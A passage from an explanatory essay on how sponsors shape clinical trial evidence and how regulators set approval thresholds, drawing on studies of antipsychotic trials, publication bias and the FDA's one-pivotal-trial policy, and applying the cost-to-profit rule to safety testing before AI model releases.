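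The gap doesn't appear in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven earlier studies of surgery, five of which found a link between industry funding and positive results. Only two of the eleven searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link. However, *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a 2026 review of a spinal implant, cites a study of 100 orthopaedic trials that found favourable results in about 85 percent of the industry-funded ones, a significantly higher share than among the rest.

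### Drugs that beat each other

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. They replaced the drug names in the abstracts with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", removed the doses, and asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30 sponsored trials with abstracts, the abstract favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

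The doctors rated abstracts, so some of this pattern may come from how the companies described their results. Heres and colleagues then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and found many design choices that could have helped the sponsor's drug. They stress that they have no proof these choices changed any result, but their examples are still the best guide to what a reviewer should look for.

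### The rival and its dose

The sponsor's most important decision is what to compare its drug with. Suppose a new drug helps 50 percent of patients, and a trial gives it to 100 patients and a rival treatment to another 100. The table shows the chance that the new drug does better by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05).

| Rival treatment | Patients it helps | Chance that the new drug wins |
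|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 30% | 84% |
| Older, weaker drug | 40% | 30% |
| Best current drug | 50% | 2.5% |

The drug is the same in every row. Beating a placebo shows that it has an effect, which a regulator needs to know, but not that patients should switch to it. A reviewer can ask what these patients would otherwise take and whether the trial includes it. The reviewer can also list every rival that the sponsor has tested its drug against and check whether an obvious one is missing. Oostrom finds that companies choose weaker rivals for their drugs than other funders do.

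A sponsor that includes a strong rival drug can still give it at the wrong dose. Heres and colleagues describe doses too low for the rival to work well and doses high enough to cause side effects. By the mid-1990s, studies had found that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses add movement disorders but no benefit. Some trials that compared it with other companies' drugs allowed 10 or 12 milligrams, while risperidone's maker used 2 to 6. Trials of olanzapine often capped the dose at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose.

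Reviewers can compare the rival drug's dose with treatment guidelines and, better still, with the dose its own maker uses in trials. A mismatch doesn't prove bad intent. In the CATIE trial, which the US National Institute of Mental Health funded, patients on olanzapine took an average of 20.1 milligrams. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, the equivalent dose of ziprasidone would have been 160 milligrams, but patients on ziprasidone took 112.8, about 30 percent less. Olanzapine did better, and some critics attributed this to its higher dose.

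### What the trial measures

Patients want to live longer or feel better, but those outcomes take time to measure. A sponsor may instead use a surrogate, a quicker measure expected to predict them, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A surrogate can improve while patients do worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, two drugs reduced irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those given a placebo. Reviewers should ask whether earlier drugs that improved the surrogate also helped patients live longer or feel better.

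A composite endpoint counts a patient who has any one of several events. Suppose 5 percent of patients die whether or not they take the drug, but the drug cuts the share who survive and go to hospital from 15 to 10 percent. The composite falls from 20 to 15 percent, so the company can truthfully report that its drug reduced "death or hospital admission" by a quarter, even though it prevented no deaths. Regulators can address this by asking for the results for each event separately.

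Sponsors can also switch outcome measures after seeing the data. If a useless drug is compared with placebo on ten unrelated measures, it has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better on each, so its chance of looking better on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 percent. The original report of GlaxoSmithKline's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers presented the drug as effective. Independent researchers who reanalyzed the raw data found the drug no better than placebo on any efficacy measure the company had specified in advance. To catch a switch, a reviewer can compare the main measure in the report with the one in the trial's registration and look for changes made after the trial ended.

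Even with a fixed endpoint, the sponsor can choose how to handle dropouts, who made up 29 percent of the average treatment group in Oostrom's data. One method uses each dropout's last score, and another ignores dropouts. Heres and colleagues found a trial in which the first method showed no significant difference between the drugs, but the report gave the detailed results of the second.

A sponsor that doesn't expect its drug to beat a rival may run a noninferiority trial, which aims to show only that the drug isn't much worse. The result depends on the margin, which is how much worse the sponsor allows its drug to be. In some of the antipsychotic trials, a drug counted as equally good if it achieved just over 60 percent of the rival's effect. If the rival improved patients' scores by 20 points, a drug that improved them by a little over 12 would qualify. The reviewer should check that the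 sponsor fixed the margin before the trial and ask whether patients would consider such a loss small.

### Who takes part, and for how long

A trial comparing two drugs can favor the newer one if some participants have already taken the older one without success. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were compared with it in trials, so some participants might already have failed to benefit from it. Suppose each drug helps half of new patients, but 30 percent of participants did not benefit from the older drug before, and it helps only 20 percent of them now. The older drug then helps 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 percent of participants. If the newer drug still helps 50 percent, it appears 9 percentage points better, although the two work equally well for new patients. Heres and colleagues note that reports seldom state whether the trial excluded such patients.

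A trial's result can also depend on how ill its patients are. Oostrom describes a dispute over St. John's wort, a herbal remedy that a 1996 analysis had found better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that even the herb's strongest advocates didn't claim it worked for patients that ill. A reviewer should compare the patients a trial admits with the people who would take the product.

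Some companies follow a short trial with a longer one that keeps only the patients who responded. The longer trial can show how many of them relapse, but it gives little evidence of how well the drug works for everyone who starts it. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the number of patients who started the first trial with the number who finished the second.

The length of a trial can also favour one drug. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine in steps, but not that of olanzapine, so olanzapine can reach its full effect sooner. This gives it an advantage in a short trial, although raising a dose quickly may cause more side effects. Short trials also miss harms that take months to appear. The average trial in Oostrom's sample lasted nine weeks, and many patients take these drugs for far longer.

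### How many patients

A trial can be large enough to show a drug's benefit and much too small to show its harms. The earlier trial had 100 patients in each group, which is also the average size of a treatment group in Oostrom's sample. If 50 percent of patients respond to the drug and 30 percent to the placebo, a trial of that size has an 84 percent chance of showing that the drug beats placebo. Suppose the drug also doubles the rate of a serious side effect, from 5 to 10 percent.

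The typical error in the difference between the two groups (its standard error) is

√(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) ≈ 0.037

The true difference of 0.05 is only 1.35 times this standard error, and a significant result needs 1.96 times. The trial will therefore detect the difference only if chance adds at least 0.61 standard errors to it. The probability of that, which is the trial's power, is 27 percent. About three in four such trials would find "no significant difference" in a side effect that the drug has doubled. The sponsor would need about 430 patients in each group for 80 percent power and about 580 for 90 percent.

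A reviewer can spot the problem by looking at the range of differences that the data allow instead of the p-value. If 5 of 100 patients on placebo and 10 of 100 on the drug had the side effect, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 2 percentage points fewer cases on the drug to 12 points more, which can't rule out serious harm. Even if none of 100 patients has a given side effect, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. The same reasoning applies when an AI developer tests a model on a dangerous task a few times and reports no successes.

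Heres and colleagues found that some reports left out side effects known to be common with the sponsor's drug, such as weight gain with olanzapine. They also found that companies presented the same trial at several conferences under different lead authors, which could make readers think that several independent trials had agreed.

### Better drugs or better-looking trials?

Companies may win so often because they run only the trials they expect to win. A company usually has early data on its drugs and drops those that do badly. A university might test a drug because nobody knows whether it works, and would then get a favorable result less often even if both designs were fair. Comparing company trials with other trials, as Lundh and colleagues do, can't distinguish this explanation from bias.

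The trials in Heres and colleagues help with this, because two companies can't both be right about which of their drugs is better for the same patients. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 such studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine was better than risperidone, and risperidone was better than quetiapine. These differences could explain some of the wins for olanzapine and risperidone, but quetiapine's wins over them need another explanation. Companies might have designed trials to favour their drugs, or run fair trials and published only the wins.

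Oostrom separates these explanations more carefully. She gathered 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and compared how each drug did against the same alternative when its maker was involved and when it wasn't. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Because both sets of trials compare the same two drugs, neither a better drug nor a weaker rival can explain the difference.

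In her sample, involvement by a drug's maker raised the drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in the trial by 0.17 standard deviations, or 49 percent of the average advantage. It also raised the chance of a statistically significant advantage by 10 percentage points, from a base of 24 percent. The difference was larger (83 percent) when she compared only industry-funded trials with one another, as one would expect if each company tilts the same comparison toward its own drug.

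A company might still test its drug early, when luck has made it look good, while others test it later. When Oostrom includes only trials published after the drug's approval, the effect shrinks by only 15 percent.

She then asks whether companies design or publish trials differently. Within a pairing, sponsored and other trials had similar doses, lengths, numbers of patients and severity of illness. She estimates that visible differences account for about 4 percent of the sponsorship effect, although the confidence interval runs from −38 to 45 percent.

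Publication accounts for much more of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored trials were more likely to reach a journal if the sponsor's drug had done well, and this link was much weaker in other trials. Oostrom found published or reported results for only 23 percent of 163 registered antidepressant trials, which suggests that companies and others run about four trials for every one with visible results. If the missing trials resemble the 77 unpublished ones she could find, hidden results explain about 50 to 90 percent of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many are missing. These figures are rough, as she says, but they suggest that the hidden runs discussed in the previous section are the larger problem.

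Her evidence on timing fits this. In 2005, leading medical journals stopped publishing trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients, and the sponsorship effect then shrank. Reporting rules and publishing habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

Her finding doesn't rule out that companies tilt their designs. She compares trials of the same two drugs, so her estimate excludes any advantage from the choice of rival, the choice that could help a company most in the example above. Her data also don't capture how closely doctors monitored patients, how likely patients were to take their pills, or every limit on a rival's dose. Antipsychotics, the drugs that Heres and colleagues studied, make up only about a quarter of her sample, and the estimated sponsorship effect for antipsychotics alone was too uncertain to distinguish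 from zero.

### What companies do between trial phases

Drug companies usually test a drug on a small group of patients in phase II and, if it looks promising, on a larger group in phase III, which the regulator relies on most. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) measured how much of companies' success in phase III comes from dropping weak drugs after phase II. They collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 trials on the US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov.

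In trials by universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors, about 35 percent of results were significant in phase II and about 35 percent in phase III. In industry trials, the share rose from 45.7 percent in phase II to 70.6 percent in phase III. Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition, and estimated how a drug's chance of continuing to phase III depended on its phase II result. They then calculated how many phase III results would have been significant if companies had done nothing except drop weak drugs.

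| Sponsor | Rise in significant results, phase II to III | Explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest drug companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

The innocent explanation therefore works almost completely for the largest companies but poorly for the rest. Smaller companies were more likely to continue after a weak phase II result, yet their phase III results were much better than those phase II results would predict. The number of their phase III results also jumped at the threshold for significance, which suggests that some of these companies withheld results that fell short. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have less reputation to lose. They found no sign that companies in general nudged results just over the threshold, the way researchers in several academic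 fields appear to.

The calculation assumes that a drug's phase III result will on average be as strong as its phase II result, after allowing for differences such as trial size. Luck in phase II would make phase III results weaker than this, and larger trials would make them stronger. More important for a reviewer, a p-value doesn't show whether the rival drug was weak or given at the wrong dose, or whether the endpoint mattered to patients. The ten largest companies seem to report their main results honestly, but their trial designs may still be unfair.

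Openness about the design may not remove the advantage either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Sponsors that made the full protocol available got favourable results about as often (90 percent) as those that didn't (84 percent). The basic persuasion model predicts this similarity, since the applicant in that model gains from a design that everybody can see. Researchers cite successful trials more, so these percentages overstate how often sponsors get favourable results.

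### When choosing the best patients helps the approver

Letting a sponsor pick its patients isn't always bad for the approver. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study a researcher who draws many cases and shows the approver only the best. The approver knows how many cases the researcher drew and takes that into account.

Suppose a drug either does nothing or raises every patient's health score by 1 point. Without the drug, scores vary by about 1 point from patient to patient, and the approver knows how they are distributed. The approver sees one treated patient and approves the drug if the score is above a cutoff, set so that a useless drug passes 20 percent of the time. The sponsor may treat a random patient, or it may look at ten candidates and treat the healthiest. In the second case, the approver raises the cutoff so that a useless drug still passes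 20 percent of the time. The table shows the chance that an effective drug is approved.

| How patients' scores vary | Random patient | Healthiest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 56% | 82% |
| Gumbel distribution | 45% | 45% |
| Exponential distribution | 54% | 46% |

Very high scores are rare under a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the healthiest patient in one group of ten is about as healthy as the healthiest in another. Selecting the healthiest patient from each group therefore lowers the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.59, which makes a 1-point improvement easier to see. The exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, so the healthiest of ten may be exceptionally healthy, and selection raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.24. Under the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, selection raises the average score without changing the spread,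 so the approver can subtract the increase and be as well informed as before.

When the approver sees a single case, the effect of a larger pool depends on F, the probability that a patient's score falls below a given level. A larger pool always helps the approver if the logarithm of −log F curves downward as the score increases, and always hurts the approver if it curves upward. When the approver sees several cases, a stronger condition on F guarantees that a larger pool helps.

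In an earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues apply this to a trial in which the researcher gives the drug to the healthiest patients and puts the least healthy in the control group. The approver can still learn more than it would from a random trial. The sponsor also gains if the approver leans toward refusing, because the better evidence persuades a sceptic, but loses if the approver leans toward approving. An approver that finds it costly to study many cases may prefer to let the researcher choose a few from a large pool, because each case then provides more information.

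Researchers can sometimes rig the groups in this way even when a trial is supposed to assign patients at random. Many trials assign patients in small blocks, for example two to the drug and two to placebo in every four. A researcher who knows the first three assignments in a block can predict the fourth and choose the next patient to suit it. Di Tillio and colleagues cite a finding that reported treatment effects were up to 41 percent larger in trials that failed to hide upcoming assignments. Lundh and colleagues found that company trials were no worse than others at hiding them, so this kind of rigging is unlikely to explain the sponsorship gap.

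The approver's gain can disappear if it doesn't know about the selection. In the example with the normal distribution, an approver that kept the cutoff meant for a random patient would approve 89 percent of useless drugs instead of 20 percent. Di Tillio and colleagues show that an unsuspecting approver can still benefit if it was strongly inclined to refuse, because its cutoff is then so high that selection adds few false passes and more true ones. Uncertainty about the size of the pool also tends to hurt the approver, although a selected sample can still be better than a random one.

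The effect of selection also depends on how the sponsor chooses patients. In the example, the drug helps every patient equally, and the sponsor picks patients by how healthy they were beforehand. A drug company is often more interested in patients who will respond well to the drug. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) compare these two kinds of selection in a simpler model where the approver needs strong evidence. The approver gains when the researcher assigns patients to treatment by how healthy they would be without it, but loses when the researcher picks those who benefit most or reports only some of the outcomes. The choices that Heres and colleagues describe, such as continuing only with patients who responded, are closer to the kinds that harm the approver.

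People may also fail to allow for sample manipulation as the theory requires. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested the model in a laboratory, with some participants acting as researchers and others as approvers. The researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicts, but the approvers' decisions differed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate. A reviewer of a real trial can at least ask how many candidates the sponsor screened for every patient it enrolled, and why it turned the others away.

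## Setting the evidence threshold for approval

After checking a test's design, an approver still has to decide how strong the result must be. In the examples so far, the 90 percent threshold came from the approver's own payoffs. An approver that can commit to a stricter threshold in advance can do much better, but the right threshold also depends on what testing costs and which applicants it attracts.

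### When testing is free

In the release example, with a prior of 70 percent, the developer's best test passes 26 percent of dangerous models and the approver gains nothing. Suppose the approver instead announces that it will approve only at 99 percent. The developer then needs

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.99, so x ≈ 0.024.

The developer's best test now passes 2.4 percent of dangerous models, and the developer gets 71 releases per hundred models instead of 78. The test still passes every safe model, so all seven lost releases are dangerous models. The approver now gains 64 per hundred models, close to the 70 it would gain from a perfect test.

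The approver has to stick to its announced threshold. Evidence that supports 95 percent confidence gives the approver an average gain of 0.5 per model, so an approver that decides case by case would accept it. Knowing this, the developer would never go beyond 90 percent. A published rule can hold the approver to the higher threshold, and so can the prospect that many later applicants will remember an exception.

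The threshold also has to be achievable with the best available test. If that test passes every safe model and 5 percent of dangerous ones, a pass justifies only 98 percent confidence that a model is safe. A threshold of 99 percent would then block every model, and the approver would lose the gain of 56 per hundred models available at a threshold the test can meet.

### When the applicant pays for testing

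A strict threshold has another drawback if each result costs the applicant money. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) adds this cost to Brocas and Carrillo's setting, in which the applicant keeps testing in public until the posterior is high enough to win approval or so low that the applicant gives up. Raising the posterior required for approval also raises the posterior at which the applicant gives up, because an applicant further from approval has less reason to keep paying for tests after bad news.

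The release example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose testing is expensive enough that a developer facing a 90 percent threshold gives up when the posterior falls to 40 percent. It then spends an average of about 30 percent of the value of a release on testing. The table shows what happens to 100 models at stricter thresholds if the price of testing stays the same and delay costs nothing.

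| Approval threshold | Developer gives up at | Models released | Dangerous models released | Approver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 52% | 42 | 2 | 21 |
| 97% | 61% | 25 | 1 | 17 |
| 99% | Never starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approver does best with a threshold of about 95.5 percent. Beyond that, it loses more from safe models that the developer abandons than it gains from keeping out dangerous ones. Above about 98 percent, the developer doesn't begin testing.

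Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control, which they match to stages in the history of American drug regulation.

Under applicant control, the applicant decides when to submit and can submit only once. The approver must decide on the evidence submitted, so the applicant stops testing as soon as the posterior reaches 90 percent. In the early twentieth century, American companies could market a drug whenever they liked and leave doctors and patients to judge the evidence.

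If neither side can commit, the approver can refuse to decide and wait for more results. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a power of this kind in 1938, after a toxic medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. In the example, the approver doesn't pay for more evidence and delay doesn't hurt it, so it would always prefer another result to an approval. The developer foresees this and never starts testing. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, delay also hurts the approver, which limits its demands, but its threshold is still higher than under either of the other arrangements.

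An approver that can commit announces a threshold at the start and keeps to it. Henry and Ottaviani associate this arrangement with the 1962 amendments that followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. The approver sets a lower threshold than it would without commitment. Without commitment, its threshold would already be the best response to the point at which the applicant gives up, so lowering it slightly does the approver almost no direct harm. The lower threshold also persuades the applicant to keep testing for longer, which benefits the approver. Both sides therefore prefer this arrangement to one in which nobody commits.

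### When costly testing favours applicant control

Henry and Ottaviani judge each arrangement by the two sides' combined payoff minus the cost of testing. In the release example, which arrangement is best depends on that cost. The table gives totals per hundred models, with each release worth 1 to the developer.

| Price of testing | Best committed threshold | Total gain, applicant control | Total gain, committed approver |
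|---|---|---|---|
| Half the earlier price | 98.5% | 48 | 60 |
| The earlier price | 95.5% | 30 | 30 |
| One and a half times the earlier price | 93.5% | 18 | 15 |

When testing is cheap, an approver that commits to a threshold can demand strong evidence and still approve most safe models. When testing is expensive, its demands lead developers to abandon too many safe models, and it ignores what they spend and what they would earn. Henry and Ottaviani find that a high cost of delay also favours applicant control. Under all three arrangements, applicants give up earlier than a planner who counted both sides' payoffs would want.

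Under applicant control, however, the applicant gets the whole gain. The approver approves exactly where it is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so the total of 18 in the last row is all profit for the developer. The case for applicant control therefore holds only for a regulator that values a company's profit as much as the public's benefit. A regulator that represents patients, or people whom an AI model might harm, would commit whatever testing costs.

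### Thresholds that fall over time

An approver can gain by lowering its threshold when the applicant is about to give up. In the example with the original price of testing, the approver commits to 95.5 percent, and the developer gives up when the posterior falls to 54 percent. The approver could then offer to approve at 93 percent. An approval at that level is still worth 0.3 to the approver, and the developer would keep testing until the posterior fell to 46 percent. About 61 of every hundred developers would otherwise give up, and one in six of them would now win approval. The approver's gain per hundred developers would rise from 21 to 24.

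*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) proves that the best rule lowers the approval threshold gradually. The threshold stays fixed until the applicant is about to quit. After that, each time the posterior reaches a new low, the threshold drops just enough to keep the applicant testing. It never goes back up, even if the results improve. If the posterior falls far enough, the approver lets the applicant quit. An approver that ran the tests itself would keep a single threshold, so the threshold falls only because the approver has to motivate someone else to run them.

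The rule implies that products approved after long testing should turn out to be bad more often than products approved quickly. In the example, 4.5 percent of the models approved at the original threshold are dangerous, compared with 7 percent of those approved after the concession.

McClellan then lets the applicant start with private information, such as a drug company's results from animal studies. A confident applicant may be able to choose a fast track with a low initial threshold. If its results fall to a set level, it leaves the fast track and faces a higher threshold. An applicant with bad private news could also choose the fast track, but it would be more likely to drop out, so the higher threshold deters it more than it deters a confident applicant. The FDA's fast-track procedures have a similar purpose, and McClellan argues that models with a single decision-maker can't explain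 them.

The falling threshold depends on the approver seeing every result and knowing what testing costs the applicant. An applicant that could hide good results or exaggerate its costs would have a reason to seem about to quit. There is also no reason to lower the threshold when testing costs little compared with the value of approval, because the applicant would keep testing anyway.

### Thresholds that deter bad applicants

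A threshold also affects which products companies submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a drug company can pay $10 million for a trial. A useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing and an effective one has an 80 percent chance. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and gives a useless drug a 5 percent chance of approval. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to earn 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the company expects to earn $50 million from the same trial, which is $40 million more than the trial costs. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, then for every 21 trials, one useless drug and 0.8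 effective ones win approval on average, so 56 percent of approved drugs are useless.

The condition for keeping such companies out follows directly. If α is the chance that a useless product passes, R is the profit from approval and C is the cost of the trial, entering with a useless product doesn't pay as long as

α × R ≤ C, or α ≤ C/R.

Aleksey Tetenov set out this cost-to-profit rule in a 2016 working paper. In the example, it allows a false-approval rate of up to 10 percent when the profit is $100 million and up to 1 percent when the profit is $1 billion. The regulator doesn't need to know what share of applicants have bad products, which a threshold for the posterior requires. But it needs to estimate the profit, unless it uses the rewards based on e-values that Bates and colleagues propose.

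Real companies are rarely certain that their product is useless, and the rule is less effective at keeping out companies that only suspect it is. Suppose the regulator in the $1 billion example sets α at 0.5 percent, half of what the rule allows. A company that thinks its drug has a 0.7 percent chance of working would still expect to make money by entering, and nearly half of the approvals for such drugs would be mistakes.

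There is a simple limit on how bad this can get. A company that cares only about expected profit enters only if its chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that it has a useless drug and wins approval can't be more than α. The share of approvals that are false is therefore at most

α / (C/R) = αR/C.

The regulator would have to set α at a tenth of C/R, or 0.1 percent in the example, to be sure that no more than 10 percent of approvals are false. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, derive a tighter limit on the share of false approvals and show that some mixture of applicants comes arbitrarily close to it. They also identify the thresholds at which an approver that knows nothing about its applicants' beliefs never loses on average. If a bad approval loses the approver nine times as much as a good one gains it, these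 thresholds are the ones that keep the tighter limit at or below 10 percent.

Companies that dislike risk need better odds before they apply, so fewer doubtful products reach the approver. Shi and colleagues estimate this effect for a $200 million trial of a drug that would earn $25 billion if it worked and at most $800 million if it didn't. With a single trial at a p-value threshold of 1 percent, up to 39 percent of approvals could be false if companies are indifferent to risk, and up to 23 percent if they are highly averse to it. However, an approver that treats cautious companies as indifferent to risk may set a threshold so strict that none of them apply.

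### Which costs deter

A company can also choose the size of its trial. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models this choice and finds a critical p-value threshold. At any stricter threshold, no product worse than the existing ones enters. Tightening further would only discourage good products, so the best threshold is never stricter than the critical one.

The critical threshold again follows the cost-to-profit rule. A product exactly as good as the existing ones passes with probability α however many patients the trial has, so its maker would run the smallest trial allowed. The maker breaks even when α equals the total cost of that trial divided by the revenue from approval.

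Applying their model to rough public figures, Hossain and colleagues find that the usual threshold of 5 percent is about right for cancer drugs with typical lifetime revenues and a median fixed cost of $648 million. For a cancer drug that would earn only about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10 and 20 percent, which suggests that the usual standard keeps out some useful drugs. Tetenov likewise concluded that regulators could allow a false-approval rate of up to 15 percent for an average drug without attracting useless ones.

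Bates and colleagues are more worried, mainly because they count different costs. They assume that the final trials cost $50 million, whereas Hossain and colleagues' fixed costs include research and development. A company that has already developed a drug has spent that money, so only the remaining cost can deter it from testing the drug. Bates and colleagues point out that companies have an almost endless supply of abandoned drug candidates. The lower figure is the better guide for these drugs.

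Hossain and colleagues also find that a regulator can be misled by looking only at the companies that apply. A looser threshold attracts products that are slightly better than existing ones, and many of these fail in small trials. The failure rate among good applicants can therefore rise even though the regulator loses fewer good products overall.

### One pivotal trial or two

The FDA's best-known threshold is the number of pivotal trials, the large trials on which it bases its decision. For decades it usually expected two. The law hasn't required two since 1997, when Congress allowed approval on one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the FDA would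 now normally ask for one such trial and confirmatory evidence, which could come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies or related drugs. The FDA may still ask for more trials if it isn't clear how a drug works, or if the trial measured a short-term or surrogate outcome or had some other weakness.

The announcement partly described existing practice. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017, new drugs have most often been approved on the basis of one study. In early 2026, BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reported that companies were still waiting for formal guidance and wanted to know when the FDA would insist on two trials. Former officials also raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift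 to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). A December 3, 2026 column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still treated one trial as the FDA's standard.

Prasad and Makary give the figures needed to apply the cost-to-profit rule. An inert drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

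| Requirement | Chance that an inert drug passes | Cost of the trials | Profit above which testing an inert drug pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials | 0.0625% | $60–300 million | $96–480 billion |
| One trial | 2.5% | $30–150 million | $1.2–6 billion |

Dropping the second trial makes an ineffective drug 40 times more likely to pass by luck and halves the cost of testing it, so the break-even profit falls by a factor of 80. Few if any drugs earn the amounts in the first row, but many earn those in the second.

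The confirmatory evidence makes up some of the difference. If it stopped nine in ten ineffective drugs, the break-even profit would rise to between $12 billion and $60 billion. Whether the new default is strict enough depends largely on how often this evidence exposes an ineffective drug, and Prasad and Makary give no estimate. Bates and colleagues list other safeguards that the rule leaves out. Insurers may not pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and a company that sells ineffective drugs may lose its reputation.

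Prasad and Makary defend the change by arguing that companies no longer test inert substances blindly, because they know much more about how a drug acts before they test it. They also argue that two badly designed trials are no better than one, and they acknowledge criticism that the FDA has let companies compare new drugs with treatments that Americans no longer use. Requiring a second trial doesn't fix a weak comparison drug or a poor outcome measure, and it keeps some effective drugs from patients. If each trial has an 80 percent chance of showing that an effective drug works, the drug passes both only 64 percent of the time.

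Prasad and Makary's first argument is about the drugs companies test now, whereas the cost-to-profit rule is about the drugs companies would test if approval became cheaper. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development. The rule predicts that some of the additional drugs will be ones that weren't worth testing before, so the regulator should watch whether a larger share of drugs later proves useless.

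The FDA has sometimes accepted even weaker evidence. Bates and colleagues cite its approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a significant result and one without. If the FDA approved any drug with a significant result in at least one of two trials, it would approve about 4.9 percent of inert drugs. With trial costs of $50 million, testing an inert drug would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than about $1 billion.

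### When release is worth billions and tests are cheap

For AI developers, the cost of testing can be tiny compared with the profit from a release. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $1 million and a release is worth $1 billion. To deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous, the tests would have to pass no more than 0.1 percent of dangerous models. If a release is worth $10 billion, the limit is 0.01 percent. The cost of training the model doesn't deter the developer from applying, because that money is already spent.

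Showing that a test meets such a limit would be very hard. To be 95 percent sure that a test passes fewer than 0.1 percent of dangerous models, the approver would have to run it on about 3,000 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. Repeated runs on a single model would not replace these trials, because every run may miss the same danger.

An approver can't get much deterrence from the evidence threshold alone in these conditions, but it can also change the cost of applying and the developer's gain from approval. If a test passes 5 percent of dangerous models and a release is worth $1 billion to the developer, applying has to cost $50 million to deter developers with dangerous models. An application fee could raise the cost to that level, but developers with safe models would also have to pay it, and small ones might not be able to.

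A limited first release instead reduces the profit at stake. If the tests cost $1 million and pass 5 percent of dangerous models, the developer of a dangerous model can't expect to profit from testing it unless the first release could earn more than $20 million. The approver can then ask for stronger evidence before allowing a wider release.

Penalties after release also reduce the expected profit. If d is the chance that someone discovers the danger and L is what the developer then loses, the rule becomes

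α × (R − dL) ≤ C.

If R is $1 billion, the chance of discovery is 50 percent and the loss is $2 billion, a dangerous release earns nothing on average, whatever the test's false-pass rate. As with strict liability, this works only if the developer can pay. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani study how to combine approval before release with later withdrawal and liability.

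Deterrence matters less if developers don't know whether their models are dangerous. The approver then mainly needs the threshold to separate safe models from dangerous ones, and cheap testing helps because it allows a stricter threshold. But testing may cost developers more than they spend on computing and staff. If a month of testing lets a rival release first, the delay may cost far more than the tests, and an approver that ignores this could set a threshold so strict that developers abandon safe models.

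A strict threshold, like registration, may also push applicants toward faking results. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020) point out in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation* that a higher threshold makes an honest search for convincing evidence harder. An AI developer may be able to pass without faking anything, by choosing easier prompts or rerunning a cheap test in private until the model passes. An approver that raises its threshold therefore also needs rules about the test itself.

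## Writing a minimum standard for tests that applicants design

An evidence threshold limits what the approver will accept, but the applicant still chooses the test that produces the evidence. A minimum test standard, or floor, restricts that choice, for example by requiring a certain detection rate, sample size, amount of effort or pass mark.

### What a detection-rate floor adds

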